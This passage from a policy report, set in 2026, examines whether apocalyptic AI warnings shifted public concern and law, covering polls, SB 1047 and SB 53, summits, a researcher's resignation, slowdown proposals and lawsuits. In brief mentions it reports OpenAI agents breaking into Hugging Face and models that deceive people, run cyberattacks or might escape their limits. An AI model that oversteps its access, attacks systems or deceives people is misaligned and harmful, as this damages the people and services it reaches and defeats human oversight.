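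The later rise was mostly among liberals. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and fell from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Public First found a smaller gap between 2024 voters, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, though that question wasn't limited to extinction.

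President Trump has played down the danger, and some conservatives may be following his lead. The polls can't confirm this, and it wouldn't explain why liberals became more worried. The parties are closer on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in June and July that 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both figures were slightly higher than in the spring.

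### Whether other worries fell

If fear of extinction pushes out other worries, this should be clearest among liberals, whose fear has grown most. Yet Democrats, who overlap heavily with liberals, worry more than Republicans about AI's everyday effects as well. In the Annenberg survey, 66 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs over the next ten years. The figures were 57 and 45 per cent for the accuracy of online news, and 74 and 65 per cent for privacy. This doesn't prove that one fear causes the other, since a general dislike of AI would produce both.

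Changes over time also suggest that fear of catastrophe is not displacing worry about present harms. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the figures: nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025, and nearly eight in ten expect it to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Fear of extinction also fell after 2023 and later rose, at least among liberals. If one worry were replacing the other, they should have moved in opposite directions.

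Quinnipiac University ran the closest thing to a before-and-after test, asking Americans the same question in March and September 2026, before and after the break-in and the resignation. In March, 55 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 per cent did. This is evidence against the theory that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms, but it is equally evidence against the opposite theory, that fear of catastrophe makes people take those harms more seriously.

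There is no equally good comparison for jobs. Quinnipiac University reported in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and CBS News (2026) found 65 per cent in May, but neither poll covers the period after September. The closest later evidence is a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing his job.

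Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two worries about AI, which avoids the problem that people can rate every risk as serious. Even at the height of the September alarm, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. But misuse by people could include a future bioweapon as well as present-day fraud, so the result doesn't show that people put present harms first.

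The polls and experiments make it unlikely that warnings of extinction have greatly reduced public concern about jobs, privacy or misinformation. A fall of 2 or 3 percentage points could still have gone unnoticed, because many of these polls have a margin of error of about that size.

Concern is also easier to measure than attention. AI has rarely featured in the Ipsos survey of what worries Britons. By that measure, the public paid little attention to either extinction or biased software, and a growing fear of AI might displace worries about prices or immigration more than worries about other effects of AI.

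### Whether fear leads to action

Fear could still do harm if it made people give up. Most of the research on this question is about public health and climate change, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

Health campaigners have long tried to frighten people out of smoking or into having medical tests. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on such messages, with about 27,000 participants. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the effect was larger when the message included something people could do about the danger. They found no conditions in which the messages backfired. But an earlier review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, published in 2000, found that people reacted most defensively when they were very frightened and felt there was little they could do, for example by denying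 the danger or refusing to think about it.

Warnings about AI are closer to that second case. A smoker can call a clinic for help, whereas someone who reads that AI may kill everyone by 2036 can write to a politician, join a protest or vote, none of which offers much personal protection.

Climate change is a better comparison, because it is also a global danger that nobody can escape alone. In 2009 Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening images of climate change caught people's attention but tended to leave them feeling helpless. In 2024 a much larger study, led by Madalina Vlasceanu, tested eleven approaches on nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages were the best at getting people to share information on social media. But none of the eleven made people willing to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.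 If AI is similar, the 100 million views of Coxon's post are a poor guide to how many people would give up an evening for the cause.

Americans don't sound resigned about AI so far. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. At the Harvard event, the share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. But people can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue. In a discussion published by The Argument, the publication's director of political data pointed out that until the constitutional right to abortion ended, polls had not shown how badly its loss would hurt Republicans. Another speaker worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI.

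Resignation could also distract people from present harms, as critics fear, because someone who is sure that everyone will soon die has little reason to campaign against biased hiring software. Researchers could test this cheaply with a study similar to that of Hou and colleagues, who paid each participant $16.50. They could let participants give part of their fee to a group that works on bias or lost jobs, and check whether those who had read about extinction gave less.

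## How apocalyptic framing has affected policy

Since 2023, apocalyptic framing, which presents AI chiefly as a threat to the survival of civilisation or humanity, has appeared in speeches, bills and lawsuits. Its presence does not by itself show that it changed policy, because a government may quote a frightening warning and then pass a law it had planned years earlier.

### Von der Leyen's speech

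On 13 September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the one-sentence statement on extinction aloud to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite this as a sign that fear of AI catastrophe is already shaping political decisions.

In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly and proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to start-ups to train their models, which would speed up AI development. These measures had little to do with extinction. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and the original text dealt mainly with uses of AI such as hiring, lending and policing.

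Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act before agreeing on the final text in December 2023, including stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk". The arrival of ChatGPT contributed to this change, because the first draft contained almost nothing about systems that could do many different jobs. Warnings of catastrophe may have contributed too.

### California's two bills

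California's SB 1047 is a better test, because its supporters presented it from the start as protection against catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft it. Bareis and colleagues quote the bill's aim of reducing the danger from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

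The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. (Bareis and colleagues misdate the veto to August.) In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the public could get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of where people used a model, and would have applied strict standards even to the simplest tasks if a large system performed them.

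These are reasonable objections, but they may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI and other companies had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom begins his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describe some of the two bills' main provisions.

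| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Developers must put safeguards in place | Developers must publish their safety practices |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such duty |
| Oversight | A new state board | Developers report severe incidents to the state |
| Penalties | Liability for critical harms | Fines for breaking the law's own rules |

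The law's framing changed along with its contents. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) promoted the law as good for innovation and public trust. SB 53 still covers "catastrophic risk", but defines it as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, which a bad industrial accident could also do.

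SB 53 used calmer language than the vetoed bill, but Wiener had also dropped the demands that companies disliked most, so comparing the two bills can't show how much the language helped SB 53 pass. The more alarming bill also contributed to the later law. On the day Newsom vetoed that bill, he announced that experts would help the state design better rules, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois among the states that have since passed similar laws.

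### Paris turns away from safety

Governments devoted their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to safety. The third, which France and India co-chaired in Paris in February 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit". The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026) describes Paris as a shift away from "speculative catastrophic risks" and towards subjects such as human rights, the environment and the future of work. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

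Fifty-eight countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement did too little about national security, while Vance had warned against excessive regulation. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The Paris summit dwelt much less on catastrophe, mainly because Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and immediately revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and because European governments were afraid of falling behind America and China. Some delegates may also have been tired of hearing about the apocalypse. The summit also bears on the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. If it did, a summit with much less of it should have produced firmer commitments on those harms, but the Paris statement contained no binding commitments.

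### Coxon's thread and the call for a slowdown

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving AI would design more capable successors, which might then do the same, faster than people could check the results. Coxon wrote that stopping the race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that no private company should make such a decision alone.

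The fullest account of the episode, on a programmer's blog, is *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. The launch was planned, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The blogger thinks the thread spread because colleagues confirmed it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Senior staff had stayed silent after earlier resignations.

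Coxon was a limited witness to Anthropic's conduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise on safety. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. But he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it harder to accuse him of advertising the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

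Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
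2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially on ways to check that everyone complies.

Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

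Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that other company heads soon joined the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown on its own terms might have suited it well.

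### Courts and summits

Within a week of the call for a slowdown, on 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. American antitrust law forbids most agreements between rivals to hold back a product, because they usually harm customers. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, whereas Altman thought that safety work did not need to wait for one.

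AI companies face a lawsuit for talking about slowing down, but two others filed in November accuse them of too little caution. On November 12, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, the state of California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which it called a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

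Diplomacy produced more announcements than obligations. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Yet *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Trump saying in China that his country opposes "anything to control" the technology.

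On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027, when it chairs the G20. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).

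### How much the summer's incidents explain

Policymakers had begun to react to the summer's security incidents before Coxon became known, so the thread may not have caused the slowdown proposals, even though the two were only four days apart. On 24 August the Institute for Law & AI and a Washington think tank held a meeting in response to failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed. LawAI (2026) reports that a congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, gave the main speech, and that one of the organisers said the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks" and called for mandatory incident reports. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their tests.

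Amodei's own explanation also suggests that the incidents influenced him more than a former employee's viral post did. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be a disaster but far short of extinction. He might not have admitted to reacting to the post, but such a detailed plan probably took more than four days to prepare. Even Coxon told Mills that the incidents had made the danger evident.

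The bigger demands came when there were both incidents and a viral warning, although the comparison with earlier warnings is rough. The statements of 2023 and the resignations of 2024 and early 2026 made similar claims without a large incident to support them, and none persuaded the leading companies to call for a slowdown. In July and August 2026 there were incidents but no viral warning, and the response was mostly technical meetings and voluntary measures.

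One reason may be that the warnings changed how people interpreted the incidents. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Amodei admits that the economic damage was minimal. Melanie Mitchell largely treated it as an ordinary computer security failure, and a reader who had never heard of loss of control could have done the same. Someone who had been told for years to expect AI systems to escape their limits was more likely to see it as a first example of that.

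By the end of November, according to Kornbluh, members of Congress had proposed that AI companies report safety incidents and keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Both ideas respond directly to the summer's incidents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to ban self-improving AI, which is closer to Coxon's warning, but paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI before the thread appeared. Apocalyptic framing therefore probably made the response larger and more ambitious, while the incidents shaped most of its content and made it respectable.

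### Whether lawmakers neglected present harms

Bareis and colleagues report that critics complain bills like SB 1047 have steered American policy towards speculative dangers and away from real ones. The number of laws passed gives a rough check on this version of the distraction claim. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills introduced in American states in 2025, nearly double the number the year before. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. Even if California, New York and Illinois had all passed their laws on the most powerful models that year, these would have made up only about 2 per cent of the AI laws enacted.

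| Subject | American legislation |
|---|---|
| Fake intimate images of real people | Laws in nearly all states, and a federal law of 2025 |
| Deceptive AI-made election material | Laws in more than half of the states |
| Discrimination by automated systems | A broad law in Colorado, and one on hiring in Illinois |
| Chatbots | Nearly 100 state bills introduced in 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk from the most powerful models | Laws in California, New York and Illinois |

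The chatbot figure comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) and covers introduced bills, many of which will fail.

California offers a closer comparison, because the same legislature and governor dealt with catastrophic risks and known ones at the same time. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, the country's most famous bill on AI catastrophe, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. The legislature had passed those bills even while it was working on SB 1047.

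Counting laws has limits. One complicated bill can take more of a legislature's time than ten simple ones, and nobody has measured how many hours lawmakers spent on each subject. Passing a law also doesn't mean that it works. Colorado delayed its law on discrimination until at least June 2026, and federal courts blocked the election laws in Hawaii and California because they threatened free speech. Lawmakers might also have passed more laws on bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

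Still, most of the known obstacles to laws on present harms have causes other than apocalyptic framing. Virginia's governor, for example, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's. Trump has warned states not to regulate AI at all, though ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that they were increasingly ignoring him six months later. Congress has passed so little on either kind of risk that the claim is hard to test there. On the evidence so far, talk of catastrophe has not stopped American lawmakers from dealing with present harms, although it may have delayed them.

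### Emergency framing and executive power

In a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that fear of catastrophe could do a different kind of damage if it persuaded people to let governments bypass the usual checks on their power. They were answering Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" rules about which products companies may sell.

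Narayanan and Kapoor identify three features that each make an intervention more extraordinary. It may restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened. It may limit the freedom of people who didn't cause the harm, such as the makers of a product that a criminal might misuse. And it may rely on emergency declarations or executive orders instead of ordinary lawmaking. They want stronger reasons for an intervention the more of these features it has, though they don't reject every such measure.

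Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly that one restriction will lead to another. Governments could control nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous ability from spreading might start by licensing new models, then ban downloadable ones, and finally restrict what researchers may publish or where they may work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

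The precedents are mixed. In 1995, after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed was much narrower. The government also tried to restrict encryption and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. But surveillance also expanded after a wave of terrorism with dynamite, and that expansion lasted.

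On 10 June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Public TV reported that he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models after independent testing. Days later, the American government used emergency export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It did so without the tests and standards Amodei had asked for. NDTV's *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* calls this the kind of blunt, unilateral action that people had feared.

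The government has also acted against AI companies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but that dispute began because Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government can use its existing powers over AI companies without appealing to fears of an apocalypse. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers free speech.

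Apocalyptic framing did not lead to emergency powers in autumn 2026, when it seemed most likely to. The White House persuaded companies to sign an accord that Kornbluh describes as only "morally binding", and the government's new system for testing models is voluntary. Trump's hostility to regulation is probably the reason. A president who wanted more control over the companies could have used the alarm to justify stronger measures, so this is only modest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's warning.

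### The case that ordinary lawmaking is too slow

Supporters of faster action answer that the normal process can't keep up. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties taking effect later. In California, almost 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. METR estimates that the length of task AI can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it would grow more than thirtyfold over a period that long.

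Delay matters most when people can't undo the harm. If a law on biased hiring software comes late, some people miss out on jobs they deserved, but courts can compensate them and later applicants get fairer treatment. A law on engineered viruses might be useless if it comes late. *Radical Optionality* accepts that experts disagree deeply about where AI is heading, which makes it tempting to wait, but argues that waiting has its own risks.

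Whether to issue an emergency order or wait for a law depends heavily on the size of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that an order takes one month, a law takes 24, and either would halve the monthly risk of irreversible disaster. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, waiting for the law adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and many people would accept a hasty order to avoid that. If it is 0.001 per cent, waiting adds only about 0.01 points, and the order's damage to democratic government might easily be worse. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

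Governments can also prepare for a crisis so that they don't have to choose between a slow law and an improvised order. Chatham House recommends drafting emergency commitments in advance, because governments with a text ready can act quickly if, for instance, somebody uses an AI-designed biological weapon. Kornbluh wants Congress to write firm duties and deadlines into law, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. She argues that the older method, in which Congress passes vague laws and independent agencies fill in the details, has become weaker now that the Supreme Court lets the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies.

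These proposals partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's question about where the restrictions would stop. If a law states what counts as an emergency, what the government may do and when its powers expire, people can debate the limits calmly before an emergency occurs. The approach fails if nobody foresaw that kind of emergency, which is quite possible with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that an order can provide only a few months before other developers catch up, so governments would still have to strengthen society's defences.

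### Measures that both sides support

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their preferred approach has a political weakness. Making society more resilient takes money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict one company with a signature. Even so, they and the people who fear catastrophe agree on a fair number of practical steps:

- **Transparency and audits.** AI companies would publish their safety practices and let independent experts check them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes testing and auditing among five principles for a new law, alongside more contentious ones such as speed limits on self-improving AI.
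- **Safe harbours for research.** Outside researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in good faith would have legal protection against the companies whose models they test.
- **Incident reports.** Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, which depend on companies admitting to failures. Existing rules may have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be badly suited to events like the Hugging Face attack, and that under a narrow reading of the European rules similar incidents could go unreported.
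- **Stronger defences for weak targets.** Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies would get help to find and fix flaws in their software.
- **Checks on orders for synthetic DNA.** Suppliers would screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help against any attacker, with or without AI.

Agreement among experts has not been enough to get these measures through Congress. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits or safe harbours. The Congress elected in November seems keener to regulate, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so in practice either Trump has to accept the bill or many Republicans have to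 vote against him.
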